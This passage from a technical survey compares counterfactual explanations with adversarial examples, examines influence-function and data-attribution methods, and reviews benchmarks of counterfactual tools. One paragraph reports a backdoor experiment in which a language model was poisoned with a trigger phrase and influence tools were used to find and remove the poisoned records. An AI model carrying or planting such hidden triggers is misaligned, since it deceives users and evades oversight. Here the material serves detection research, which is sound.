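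These figures probably overstate how well the tools would agree in normal use. Pawelczyk and colleagues used Euclidean distance for every tool, let all features change, and had C-CHVAE and NAE share one autoencoder. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of changes, so a tool that changed every feature ten times as much would still score 1.00. On the other hand, the exact solutions for logistic regression all point along $w$, so the first two columns should be 1.00 in those rows. The shortfall is estimation error, presumably from searches that stop early or from limits on feature values.

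### Does the true label separate them?

Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, accepts that one optimisation problem can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples but denies that they are the same. An image classifier that was never wrong would have no adversarial examples, because nothing would fool it. Given a picture of a 3, a counterfactual tool could still return the most similar picture that the classifier calls a 9.

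Freiesleben uses this to define both terms. A counterfactual is, as before, the closest input to the query that the model classifies differently, whatever that input's true label. An adversarial example is any input within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the query that the model both misclassifies and labels differently from the query.

The tolerance for distance is the smaller of the two differences, but it can make explanations misleading. Suppose the closest approved version of an applicant has a higher salary, and a slightly more distant one has the higher salary and a different gender. If the applicant sees only the second, gender will look like part of the reason, even though it had no effect on the model's decision. An attacker doesn't need the closest example and may even prefer one further past the decision boundary, since such attacks tend to work on other models as well.

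Neither kind of tool checks the true label, yet image searches often produce errors. Freiesleben argues that this happens because training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different classification is therefore likely to be one the model never learned to handle. Tabular data usually have fewer features and simpler dependencies between them, so the same search produces fewer errors.

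This account has difficulty with inputs that have no settled true label, which Freiesleben's definition excludes from being adversarial. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that when a bank uses a prediction to decide on a loan, there is no truth independent of the decision. One could instead define the true label as whether the applicant would repay, but nobody can observe that for an applicant the tool made up.

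### Does the meaning of the change separate them?

Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent but differ in what the changed features mean to people. "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan" is an explanation because people understand income, whereas the redness of one pixel doesn't explain why a network labelled an image "building".

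Browne and Swift reject both of Wachter and colleagues' reasons for treating attacks differently. A better distance measure isn't enough, because some attacks change only one pixel, the sparsest possible change, and still explain nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since some still fool a model after someone prints and photographs them. Browne and Swift suggest that counterfactuals for images would need to refer to features inside the network that people can interpret, such as a neuron that responds to hubcaps.

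Freiesleben replies that if meaning were the only difference, attackers of tabular models could use counterfactual tools, yet researchers have built separate attacks that target features experts consider irrelevant. Freiesleben adds that some tools produce apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images without using such internal concepts. The first point is weak, because researchers may build a new tool for many reasons. The second is stronger. Freiesleben's own examples help to test both views.

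| Change | Model's new answer | By true label | By meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant earns €5,000 more and has one loan fewer | Approve | Counterfactual, if approval is right | Explanation |
| Applicant falsely reports two extra pets | Approve | Adversarial, if rejection was right | Explanation |
| Picture of a 6 loses its lower-left stroke | 5 | Counterfactual | Explanation, if the stroke counts as one feature |
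| Random dots appear around a 0 | 5 | Adversarial | Adversarial |

The two criteria, true label and meaning, conflict in the pets example. Anyone can understand the change, and the bank can learn something useful about its model from it, but it also lets an applicant cheat. The stroke is a problem for Browne and Swift's view if only individual inputs can have meaning, because each pixel means little while the whole stroke is easy to recognise. The stroke fits their view if patterns of pixels can also have meaning, but then someone has to judge which patterns do. The true label is useful in practice for finding a model's errors, while meaning affects whether a person can use the result.

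### How plausibility constraints pull them apart

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that searching only for a minimal change often gives results closer to adversarial examples than to meaningful explanations. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) explains why this happens with images: the basic counterfactual objective requires only that the class change and the image stay close to the original, and an adversarial image often does both. The objective does not require *plausibility*, meaning that the result resembles real data.

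Adding a plausibility constraint can make the two tools disagree about the same model. In the linear example, suppose the counterfactual tool must return a point within 0.5 of a real applicant the bank approved, and the only such applicant is at $(3,3)$. The closest permitted point is then about $(2.65, 2.65)$, at a distance of 2.33 from the query. DeepFool still returns $(1.6, 1.8)$, at a distance of 1. The two answers, which were identical without the constraint, are now 1.35 apart.

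The constraint also makes errors less likely, because models tend to be most accurate near their training data. Attackers want misclassified inputs, which Freiesleben notes are often easier to find at the edge of the data or just outside it.

But some attacks are constrained too. NAE searches for realistic inputs, which is why it agrees so well with C-CHVAE. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) turns attacks into counterfactuals by passing them through a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise. This filters out the fine-grained, unrealistic changes that an ordinary attack makes.

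How much the constraint matters also depends on how the model was trained. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) run a counterfactual search during training and use points from it in two ways. Early points, where no feature has changed by more than a small $\epsilon$, serve as adversarial examples, and finished ones serve as counterfactuals. They separate the two by the size of the change, whereas Freiesleben uses misclassification. Across nine datasets, this training reduced the distance between counterfactuals and real data of the target class by about 16% on average. The reduction was 59% on one synthetic dataset and negligible on Adult. The models also became more resistant to attack.

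### Comparing tools across the two families

Agreement between a counterfactual tool and an adversarial attack is weak evidence that the explanation is good. If their distance, target and constraints match, both are attempting the same calculation, so agreement mainly suggests that both searches worked. When they disagree, these settings are the first thing to check, because the difference points to estimation error or to several equally close answers only if the settings match.

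Identical outputs also don't show whether a result is an explanation or an attack. A developer looking for errors needs the true label of the returned instance, which a person usually has to provide, while an applicant needs to know whether the change is realistic and possible to make.

Some attacks also can't replace a counterfactual tool. Freiesleben warns against attacks that take a step along the gradient without minimising the distance, since the result may include unnecessary changes. An attack that works on a substitute model is good enough for an attacker if the result fools the real model, but an explanation based on the substitute may describe a boundary that the real model doesn't have.

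## Controlled experiments that separate different questions from estimation error

A researcher comparing a counterfactual tool with an attack can look up the distance, target and constraints that each one uses. The corresponding settings of an influence tool are harder to see because they are implicit in its formula. Li and colleagues state these settings explicitly, then change them one at a time on a model simple enough to give exact rankings, so estimation error can't cause any differences between the rankings.

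### What an influence score measures

Li and colleagues turn the three choices in a specification into a formula. The behaviour $B(q;\theta)$ is a number describing how a model with parameters $\theta$ handles the query $q$, such as the loss or the logit of a class, which is the raw score that the model later turns into a probability. The intervention changes training instance $k$, and the training process then produces a new model with parameters $\theta_k$. The influence of $k$ on $q$ is

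$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k)-B(q;\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ belongs to the original model and the expectation averages over any randomness in training. Li and colleagues sort the common influence tools by the version of the question that each one implies:

| Tool | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Output on the query | Add a loss that ignores the label | One step |
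| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Give the instance extra weight | One step |
| Trajectory-based tools, such as TracIn | Query loss | Give the instance extra weight | Steps added up over training |
| Influence functions | Query loss | Give the instance a tiny extra weight | Re-optimise near the finished model |
| Leave-one-out retraining | Any | Remove the instance | Retrain |

No two rows are the same, so even perfect versions of these tools could disagree. Training can also involve more than optimisation. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with learners that affect the data they receive later, so changing one instance also changes the instances that follow.

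The framework doesn't extend to the other families. A counterfactual tool changes the query rather than the training data, and most prototype tools don't use the trained model. Experiments built on this framework therefore can't show how much of the disagreement between, say, a prototype tool and a counterfactual tool comes from estimation error.

### Feature similarity as an exact influence

Feature similarity looks out of place in the table because its formula, the inner product of a training instance's features with the query's, has no term for training. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) object in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that such scores have no connection to what would happen if the data changed, but Li and colleagues construct one.

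They start by freezing the features $\phi(x)$ and letting only a linear final layer change, so that the output is $f_w(x)=w^\top\phi(x)$. The behaviour is the output on the query, $f_w(q)$. The intervention adds the loss $-f_w(x_k)$, which falls whenever the output at $x_k$ rises, whatever the label of $x_k$. The gradient of this loss is $-\phi(x_k)$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$w_k=w+\eta\,\phi(x_k)$$

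and the output on the query changes by

$$w_k^\top\phi(q)-w^\top\phi(q)=\eta\,\phi(q)^\top\phi(x_k)$$

This is the similarity score times a constant. Because the output is linear in $w$, the calculation involves no approximation.

In the six-point example, where the only feature is the position $x$, a step of size 0.01 on F raises the slope by 0.06 and the query's output by 0.084, which is 0.01 times the inner product of F and the query (8.4). An ordinary training step of the same size, which uses F's label, lowers the slope by 0.076 and raises the query's loss by 0.144. F therefore supports the positive prediction more than any other point under the first specification and is the most harmful point under the second. A gradient similarity tool, which assumes that the loss changes linearly, would estimate the rise in loss at 0.132, and only the 0.012 difference from the actual rise is estimation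 error.

The construction also shows that it is easy to find some question to which a given score is the exact answer. A bank has no reason to ask what would happen if it trained its model to score a past borrower higher regardless of whether the borrower repaid. A score's exactness under some specification is a weak reason to use it unless the user cares about that specification.

### Exact rankings on FashionMNIST

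For their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained a regularised logistic regression on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. The training objective has a single minimum, which they located almost exactly by training until the gradient's norm fell below $10^{-12}$. They then ranked 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 queries and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

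They compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if every pair of images comes in the same order in both rankings, 0 if half the pairs do, and −1 if none do. They also measured how much the top 5% of the two rankings overlapped. The last column of the table below comes from a second experiment with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs of animals and vehicles.

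| Part varied | Comparison | $\tau$, FashionMNIST | Top-5% overlap, FashionMNIST | $\tau$, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.792 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | 0.794 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.593 | 0.060 |
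| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.914 | 0.970 |
| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.384 | 0.058 |

The soft margin compares the correct class with all the others together. Like the loss, it depends only on the probability of the correct class, so one can be computed from the other. Li and colleagues prove that, when training has no randomness, two behaviours related in this way always give the same exact ranking for a single query. The two rankings can differ if a tool averages over several runs or queries.

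The hard margin compares the correct class only with the highest-scoring other class, and the logit doesn't take the other classes into account. A change that raises the correct class's logit may raise another class's logit even more, so the loss gets worse. A $\tau$ of 0.408 means that loss and logit put about 70% of pairs in the same order. Their top 5% overlap by 79%, though, so a user who looks only at the top of the list would see less disagreement than $\tau$ suggests.

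With a small extra weight of 0.00001, the ranking was close to the one from exact removal, with a correlation of 0.980. The $\tau$ of 0.771 came from a weight of 0.1, which is extreme. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, that weight amounts to adding 2,000 copies of one image. The lower figure is therefore little evidence that removing and reweighting an instance differ much in ordinary use, at least for a model of this kind.

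Ranking images by the effect of a single gradient step and ranking them with the inverse Hessian gave almost unrelated results. A single step weights every direction in parameter space equally, whereas the inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat and less to those in which it is steep. An image that barely matters after one step can therefore matter a great deal after re-optimisation. Even so, the top 5% of the two rankings overlapped by 38%, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

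This comparison wasn't entirely clean, because Li and colleagues used damping, which changes the question slightly by adding a small constant (0.01) to the Hessian's diagonal before inverting it. Damping probably didn't cause the low correlation, because very strong damping makes the inverse Hessian act like a multiple of the identity, which would bring the ranking back to that of a single step.

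Li and colleagues also measured estimation error alone by keeping the specification fixed. For one-step updates, they compared the straight-line estimate with the actual result for step sizes from 0.01 to 1. When the behaviour was the loss or the hard margin, agreement fell as the steps grew, but it stayed high for the logit, which is linear in this model's parameters. The inverse-Hessian estimate also got worse as the extra weight on an image increased.

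Li and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 results as showing the same patterns, which is true of the behaviour and the training process but not of the intervention, where the correlation dropped from above 0.7 to around zero. Oddly, the two interventions agreed on whether an image was helpful or harmful in only 5% to 11% of cases, whereas unrelated scores would agree about half the time. This may be because the network had not reached a minimum, so re-optimising it would change the query's loss in much the same way after either intervention. Flipping the sign of the removal scores to make them comparable would then turn that shared change into near-total disagreement.

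### Noisy labels and language models

Li and colleagues could not compute exact rankings for larger models, so they planted faulty training data and checked whether the tools could find it. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, some with randomly changed labels, and used each tool to search for the images that most harmed predictions on 5,000 correctly labelled ones. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve when 20% of labels were wrong. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random selection scored 0.198.

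| Tool | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

LiSSA, which approximates the inverse-Hessian calculation iteratively, clearly outperforms TracIn when both use the loss, but does clearly worse when both use the logit. A benchmark that tested only the loss, the usual default, would have led anyone planning to use the logit to choose the worse method.

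Removing the 10% of images that TracIn ranked most harmful and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn used the logit and by 1.1 points when it used the loss. These gains are less reliable than the detection scores. Randomly removing 1% of the images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, more than randomly removing 10% did, so something other than the removed data was changing accuracy by several points.

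For the language-model experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions with explanations. Of these, 500 had a wrong final answer and another 500 had an explanation from a different question. One corrupted record pairs a correct explanation, that a car key is about 2 inches long, with the answer "2 feet". Tools that measured the answer's logit or margin found the wrong answers with scores of 0.64 to 0.94, but tools that measured the explanation loss scored only 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed for mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin.

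In another test, the model learned from 500 poisoned records to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in one context. Another 500 records contained the trigger in a harmless context. The attack worked 81% of the time. TracIn scored 0.872 at finding the poisoned records when it used the answer's logit, 0.481 with the loss on the whole response, and 0.104 with the explanation loss, which was about the same as random selection. Retraining without the 500 records that TracIn ranked highest by logit cut the attack's success rate to 5.3%. Li and colleagues got 5.0% by removing the poisoned records themselves.

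They also added two missing parts to feature similarity. One describes how the training loss changes with the model's outputs, which depends on the label. The other describes how the chosen behaviour changes with the model's outputs on the query. In the search for wrong answers, plain similarity scored 0.100. At three of the four layers tested, adding either part alone lowered the score to 0.052, and adding both raised it to at least 0.976. Most of similarity's weakness on this task therefore came from omitting these parts, and its features were good enough.

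Without exact rankings, though, these tasks can't show whether a method does better because it addresses a better question or because its estimates are more accurate. The logit may suit TracIn because it captures the behaviour of interest, because linear estimates are more accurate for it, as they were on FashionMNIST, or for both reasons.

### Where influence functions depart from retraining

Li and colleagues' main experiment used a model that reaches the same minimum when retrained in different ways, which neural networks do not. Basu and colleagues had concluded that influence functions are fragile in deep learning because their estimates agreed poorly with the results of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, trace this discrepancy to five sources.

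For each model, they deleted 20 training instances, one at a time, and built a chain of models from full retraining to the influence function's estimate. Consecutive models in the chain differ in one respect, and the size of that difference is the average Euclidean distance between their outputs on the training data.

| Source | What the two models differ in | Small network, FashionMNIST | ResNet-20, MNIST digits | Transformer, Penn Treebank text |
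|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from the original random start, or continuing from the finished model | 2.968 | 4.433 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | Continuing freely, or with a penalty on moving the parameters | 0.385 | 4.061 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | Continuing to fit the labels, or holding the model to its current predictions | 0.408 | 4.940 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | Solving the resulting problem fully, or a straight-line version of it | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
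| Solver error | Solving the straight-line version fully, or approximately with LiSSA | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, all five components were 0.000. Sizes in different columns aren't comparable, because the models have different kinds of output. Within each column, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps make up at least 94% of the total. Bae and colleagues call these three gaps instead of errors because each compares correct solutions to two different problems. In Li and colleagues' terms, the gaps belong to the training process, and only linearisation and solver error are estimation error.

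The problem that influence functions do approximate has a name, the proximal Bregman response function. For a removed instance $z$ and finished parameters $\theta^s$, its solution is

$$\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big)-\frac1N\,\ell_z(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The term $D_i$ penalises any change in the model's prediction on training instance $i$. The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$, which makes the model "forget" it. The last term keeps the parameters near their original values, with damping strength $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the linearisation and solver errors but widens the proximity gap, so the estimate becomes a more accurate answer to a question that is further from what retraining would do.

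On five networks trained on MNIST, influence estimates had a rank correlation of between −0.08 and 0.12 with the results of full retraining, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the solution of the problem above. The 0.52 came from LeNet, a small image classifier, even though its linearisation and solver errors were at most 0.001. Errors that are small when measured as a distance can still change the ranking of instances, because removing a single instance usually has a tiny effect too.

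Some of the mismatch arose because the retrained models in this experiment trained for longer than the original, so the comparison mixed the effect of removing an instance with the effect of extra training. When Bae and colleagues also trained the full-data model for longer and measured the difference between it and the retrained models, the rank correlation with influence estimates improved on all four datasets, reaching 0.52 to 0.75.

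A user who wants to know what retraining would do can fairly object that answering a different question is as bad as answering theirs incorrectly. Bae and colleagues argue that many uses don't need exact retraining. In a test on MNIST with 10% of training labels randomly assigned, solving their modified problem found over 80% of the mislabelled images within the first 20% inspected, and influence functions gave similar results. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same target for language models.

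The small solver errors also depended on running LiSSA for 5,000 to 10,000 iterations and averaging five repeats. Large models often need approximations that take less compute. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested such approximations on small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, and found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the error came from a shortcut in K-FAC, a popular method that builds each layer's Hessian from two smaller matrices and so misestimates how sharply the loss curves in many directions.

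### Exact references for larger models

For a long time, researchers had exact references only for small models. One approach differentiates through every step of training to get the exact rate at which the final model changes with an instance's weight. Bae and colleagues reported in 2024 that the largest model anyone had used this approach on in full had about 300,000 parameters.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) extended the calculation to far larger models with REPLAY, a recent algorithm that computes such rates exactly for large training runs. They also fixed the random start and the order of the data, so that the finished model depended only on the training data. To test the predictions, they removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained under the same fixed conditions. The predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97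 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Existing tools reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma.

Fixing the randomness also changes the question. MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have turned out, while most earlier tools aim to predict the average over new training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom note that repeating the calculation with several seeds and averaging the results would also estimate that average.

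Long training runs remain a problem. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps on an 86-million-parameter model, 45% of the scores overflowed. Clipping the values prevented the overflow, but the correlation between the scores and retraining results was then only about 0.2. For stretches of 100 steps in a 152-million-parameter model, the correlations were 0.86 to 0.99.

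These rankings also held only for the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the rankings of the same blocks of text correlated at 0.09 or less. Two exact tools run on separately trained copies of a model could therefore give almost unrelated rankings of individual blocks. Patterns across whole categories of data, such as worked examples, carried over between runs.

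In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence with a known property, such as a grammatical construction, from the training data of GPT-2-type models and retrained the models to confirm that they no longer learned the property. They then checked whether influence tools identified the removed sentences when run on the models trained on all the data. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property. This test can show that a tool misses a group of sentences known to matter, but it doesn't give a score for each sentence, so it can't establish the correct order within that group.

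## Benchmarks of counterfactual tools

Counterfactual tools are easier to test at scale than influence tools because checking a counterfactual takes one run of the model and no retraining. Even so, most papers that introduce such a tool don't compare it with earlier ones on benchmark data, according to *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024). In an early benchmark, *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, Mazzine and Martens (2021) tested ten algorithms on 22 datasets. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, then measured how much the tools' answers differ.

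They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 tabular datasets, drew 200 queries per dataset from held-out data, and ran 12 tools on every query for both models. This would give 192,000 explanations, but some tools returned nothing for some queries. Ten of the tools produce counterfactuals. The other two, Anchors and SHAP, explain predictions through features. Anchors returns an if-then rule, while SHAP scores each feature's contribution, and the study kept the top seven features.

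The datasets are less varied than their number suggests. Some pairs, such as "diabetes" and "pima" or "chess" and "kr_vs_kp", have the same size, number of features and class balance, and appear to be the same data under two names.

### How the ten tools differ

The study splits the counterfactual tools into two groups. Plausibility tools search for instances that are both realistic and close to the query. Proximity tools search only for close instances, which can mean changing few features (sparsity) or changing them by small amounts.

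| Tool | How it finds a counterfactual | Group |
|---|---|---|
| WIT (What-If Tool) | Takes the nearest training instance that the model puts in the other class | Plausibility |
| NICE(none) | Does the same, but skips training instances that the model misclassifies | Plausibility |
| NICE(plaus) | Copies values from NICE(none)'s instance into the query, favouring realistic combinations | Plausibility |
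| CBR | Adapts similar past cases, changing at most two features | Plausibility |
| CFproto | Minimises a loss that pulls the query towards a prototype of the other class | Plausibility |
| GeCo | Evolves candidates with a genetic algorithm | Plausibility |
| NICE(prox) | Copies values as NICE(plaus) does, favouring short distances | Proximity |
| NICE(spars) | Copies values as NICE(plaus) does, favouring few changes | Proximity |
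| SEDC | Replaces values with the feature's mean or most common value | Proximity |
| DiCE | Samples random changes, then undoes those it doesn't need | Proximity |

The names DiCE and GeCo are slightly misleading here. The study's overview lists DiCE as a gradient-based tool, but its appendix shows that the researchers ran the DiCE software's random-sampling option. The tool they call GeCo is the same software's genetic option.

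In the paper that introduced NICE, Brughmans and colleagues describe the three NICE versions that copy values from a neighbour step by step. At each step, the search tries every value that still differs from the neighbour's and keeps the one with the highest reward. For NICE(spars), the reward is how far the model's score moves towards the other class. NICE(prox) divides that movement by the added distance, and NICE(plaus) weights it by how much more realistic the instance becomes. The search stops when the prediction flips. If no earlier step flips it, the search ends up copying the whole neighbour, so it always returns an answer.

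Tools can also disagree when they use the same criteria but combine them differently. Suppose one candidate is at distance 1.0 and changes four features, while another is at distance 1.2 and changes one. A tool that puts distance first picks the first candidate, and one that puts sparsity first picks the second. A tool that adds 0.05 to the distance for each changed feature picks the first (1.20 against 1.25), but with a penalty of 0.1 it picks the second (1.4 against 1.3). *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers rarely justify how they combine criteria, and that many tools use heuristics that leave the choice implicit.

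### Nine answers for one person

The study uses a 26-year-old widow from the Adult dataset to illustrate the problem. She works in craft and repair for a local government, and the model predicts that she earns less than $50,000 a year. Nine of the ten tools found a counterfactual for her, but CBR did not.

NICE(none) and NICE(plaus) returned the same real 43-year-old woman, who differs from the woman being explained in six features, including race, native country and a capital gain of $8,614. NICE(prox) and NICE(spars) copied only the 43-year-old's capital gain, which was enough to change the prediction. DiCE raised the original woman's age to 50 and her capital gain to $28,533. SEDC returned a never-married man whose family relationship is "wife".

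Brughmans and colleagues compare such answers by looking at which features each tool changes. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $E_A$ the set that tool $A$ changes. Feature span is the share of features that at least one tool changes, and feature exclusion is the share that at least one tool leaves alone:

$$\text{span}=\frac{|E_A\cup E_B\cup\dots|}{|F|}\qquad \text{exclusion}=\frac{|(F\setminus E_A)\cup(F\setminus E_B)\cup\dots|}{|F|}$$

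A third measure, feature disagreement, compares two tools at a time. It is the share of $A$'s changed features that $B$ does not change:

$$\text{disagreement of }A\text{ with }B=\frac{|E_A\setminus E_B|}{|E_A|}$$

For the widow, CFproto changes 10 of the 14 features and WIT changes seven. Both change relationship, age, occupation, native country and a census sampling weight. Together they change 10 + 7 − 5 = 12 features, so the span is 12/14, or 85.7%. A bank using these tools could avoid mentioning any of the nine features that the tools don't both change, so the exclusion is 9/14, or 64.3%. The journal article and the 2023 preprint, *Disagreement Amongst Counterfactual Explanations*, both give 57.1%, which is 8/14. This looks like a miscount in the example rather than a different definition.

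CFproto's disagreement with WIT is 5/10, or 50%, while WIT's disagreement with CFproto is 2/7, or 28.6%. The two figures differ because CFproto changes more features than WIT.

### Results on 40 datasets

The researchers calculated span and exclusion for each query and then averaged them.

| Tools included | Span, random forest | Span, neural network | Exclusion, random forest | Exclusion, neural network |
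|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four proximity tools | 37.4% | 35.6% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| Six plausibility tools | 57.5% | 59.2% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| All ten counterfactual tools | 62.1% | 63.3% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| All ten, plus Anchors and SHAP | 73.9% | 72.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Someone who can choose among the ten tools can therefore leave almost any feature out of an explanation, and can include a given feature about 60% of the time. Brughmans and colleagues worry that a bank could choose tools to hide a model's reliance on sex or race. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also addresses this kind of selective reporting.

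The pairwise results vary much more. These are for the random forest:

| Tools A and B | Disagreement of A with B | Disagreement of B with A | Values that differ between the returned instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIT and NICE(none) | 4.6% | 4.0% | 12.9% |
| NICE(prox) and NICE(spars) | 17.2% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| NICE(none) and NICE(spars) | 52.0% | 0% | 28.6% |
| CFproto and DiCE | 44.5% | 52.0% | 37.1% |
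| GeCo and WIT | 35.7% | 40.3% | 46.3% |
| CBR and SEDC | 39.1% | 63.7% | 13.6% |

WIT and NICE(none) nearly agree, as expected, since both return the nearest real instance from the other class. They differ only in whether they skip misclassified instances and in how they scale numerical features. These small differences can still change the result for a single query. For the widow, WIT returned a 29-year-old woman from Ecuador who differs from NICE(none)'s instance in eight of the 14 features. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) also notes that very similar tools can return significantly different counterfactuals.

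Two tools can differ even when their disagreement is 0% in one direction. For example, NICE(spars) only copies values from NICE(none)'s instance, so it can't change a feature that NICE(none) leaves unchanged, but it skips about half of the changes NICE(none) makes.

Sharing a goal doesn't guarantee agreement either. With the random forest, DiCE's average disagreement was 62.0% with the other proximity tools but only 47.4% with the plausibility tools. Brughmans and colleagues attribute this to the number of features each tool changes. A tool that changes many features is likely to include the ones DiCE changes, even if for a different reason.

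### What the measures miss

Span and exclusion can be high even when tools agree perfectly. NICE(prox) and NICE(spars) gave the widow identical counterfactuals that changed one feature, and their exclusion is 13/14, or 92.9%. NICE(none) and NICE(plaus) also returned identical instances, and their span is 6/14, or 42.9%. For a single tool, span is the share of features it changes, and exclusion is the share it leaves unchanged.

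Adding a tool can also never lower either measure. One very sparse tool is enough to bring exclusion close to 100%, and one tool that changes everything brings span to 100%. In tests on five datasets, *TABCF* (2024) found that three tools, including the search of Wachter and colleagues, changed every numerical feature for nearly all queries. Group size therefore explains part of the gap between the plausibility group, which has six tools, and the proximity group, which has four. A fairer comparison would average over all subsets of four plausibility tools.

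Feature type also has a large effect. Span varied from about 20% to 100% between datasets, and Brughmans and colleagues describe this as seemingly random, since it correlated only weakly with the number of features and the accuracy of the models. But they did not test the effect of feature type. Averaging their published results by type gives a span of about 91% for both models on the ten datasets with only numerical features. On the 14 datasets with only categorical features, it is 41% for the random forest and 45% for the neural network.

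This is likely because two real people rarely have exactly the same income but often have the same type of job. A native counterfactual therefore changes nearly every numerical feature, and the measures count all changes equally, however small. GeCo changed the widow's sampling weight from 195,693 to 195,695, which counts as much as changing her age from 26 to 17.

The three measures also don't account for the new values the tools assign. CFproto and WIT both change the widow's age, but one makes her 44 and the other 29. They assign different values to all five features that both change, so their instances differ in 12 of 14 values.

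The last column of the pairwise table does compare the returned instances. The printed formula counts the changed features that two tools share, but the published numbers are consistent with a count of differing values, because every tool scores zero against itself. By this measure, WIT and NICE(none) differ more than their feature disagreement of about 4% suggests. They return different real people, but those people can differ from the query in the same features, which keeps the feature disagreement low.

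Comparing values has the opposite weakness when tools change few features. If two tools each change two of 20 features, with no overlap, their instances still match in 16 values, or 80%. This may be why CBR and SEDC look similar in the last column even though most of SEDC's changes are absent from CBR's. A comparison needs both kinds of measure and should also report how many features each tool changes.

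### How failures distort the averages

According to the study, CBR changes an average of 55.1% of features with the random forest and 44.1% with the neural network. These averages can't be right for successful searches, because CBR may change at most two features, which is 40% of the features in the smallest dataset and much less in most others. GeCo's average of 74.0% with the random forest is also higher than the 62.1% span of all ten tools together, which should be at least as high as GeCo's average because span includes every feature that GeCo changes.

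These averages most likely count a failed search as changing every feature. In the NICE paper, which used the same datasets and types of model, Brughmans and colleagues report that CBR found a counterfactual for 48.3% of queries with the random forest and 62.7% with the neural network. If each failure counts as 100%, the successful counterfactuals changed only about 7% of features with the random forest and 11% with the neural network, which fits the limit of two changed features.

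Failures seem to count differently in the span figures, since those figures would otherwise be at least as high as GeCo's average. But Brughmans and colleagues use the 74% figure to explain why GeCo's instances are so far from those of other tools, and that explanation is now doubtful. Anyone comparing tools should report the failure rate separately and compare two tools only on queries both can answer.

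### Does the choice of model matter?

Brughmans and colleagues conclude that the model has little or no influence on how much the tools disagree. The average span differs by only 1.2 percentage points between the two models, and the two models' results have a correlation above 99% across datasets.

This correlation shows that datasets with a high span for one model tend to have a high span for the other. It doesn't show that the tools return the same instances for both models, or even change the same features. Much of the correlation may come from feature type, which is the same for both models. For example, the span was 100% for both models on the Hill_Valley dataset, which has 100 numerical features, even though the models performed very differently. The neural network was almost perfect, with an AUC (a measure of how well a model separates two classes) of 0.993, while the random forest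 scored 0.557, barely better than guessing.

The NICE paper offers a more direct test by checking whether a counterfactual for one model also works on the other. NICE(spars), which always finds a counterfactual, produced ones for the neural network that also worked on the random forest 68.3% of the time, and 64.4% worked in the other direction. So the learning algorithm often affects whether a counterfactual is valid, even if it hardly affects how many features the tools change. But two models are too few to say much about models in general, and *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2022) had already compared three types.

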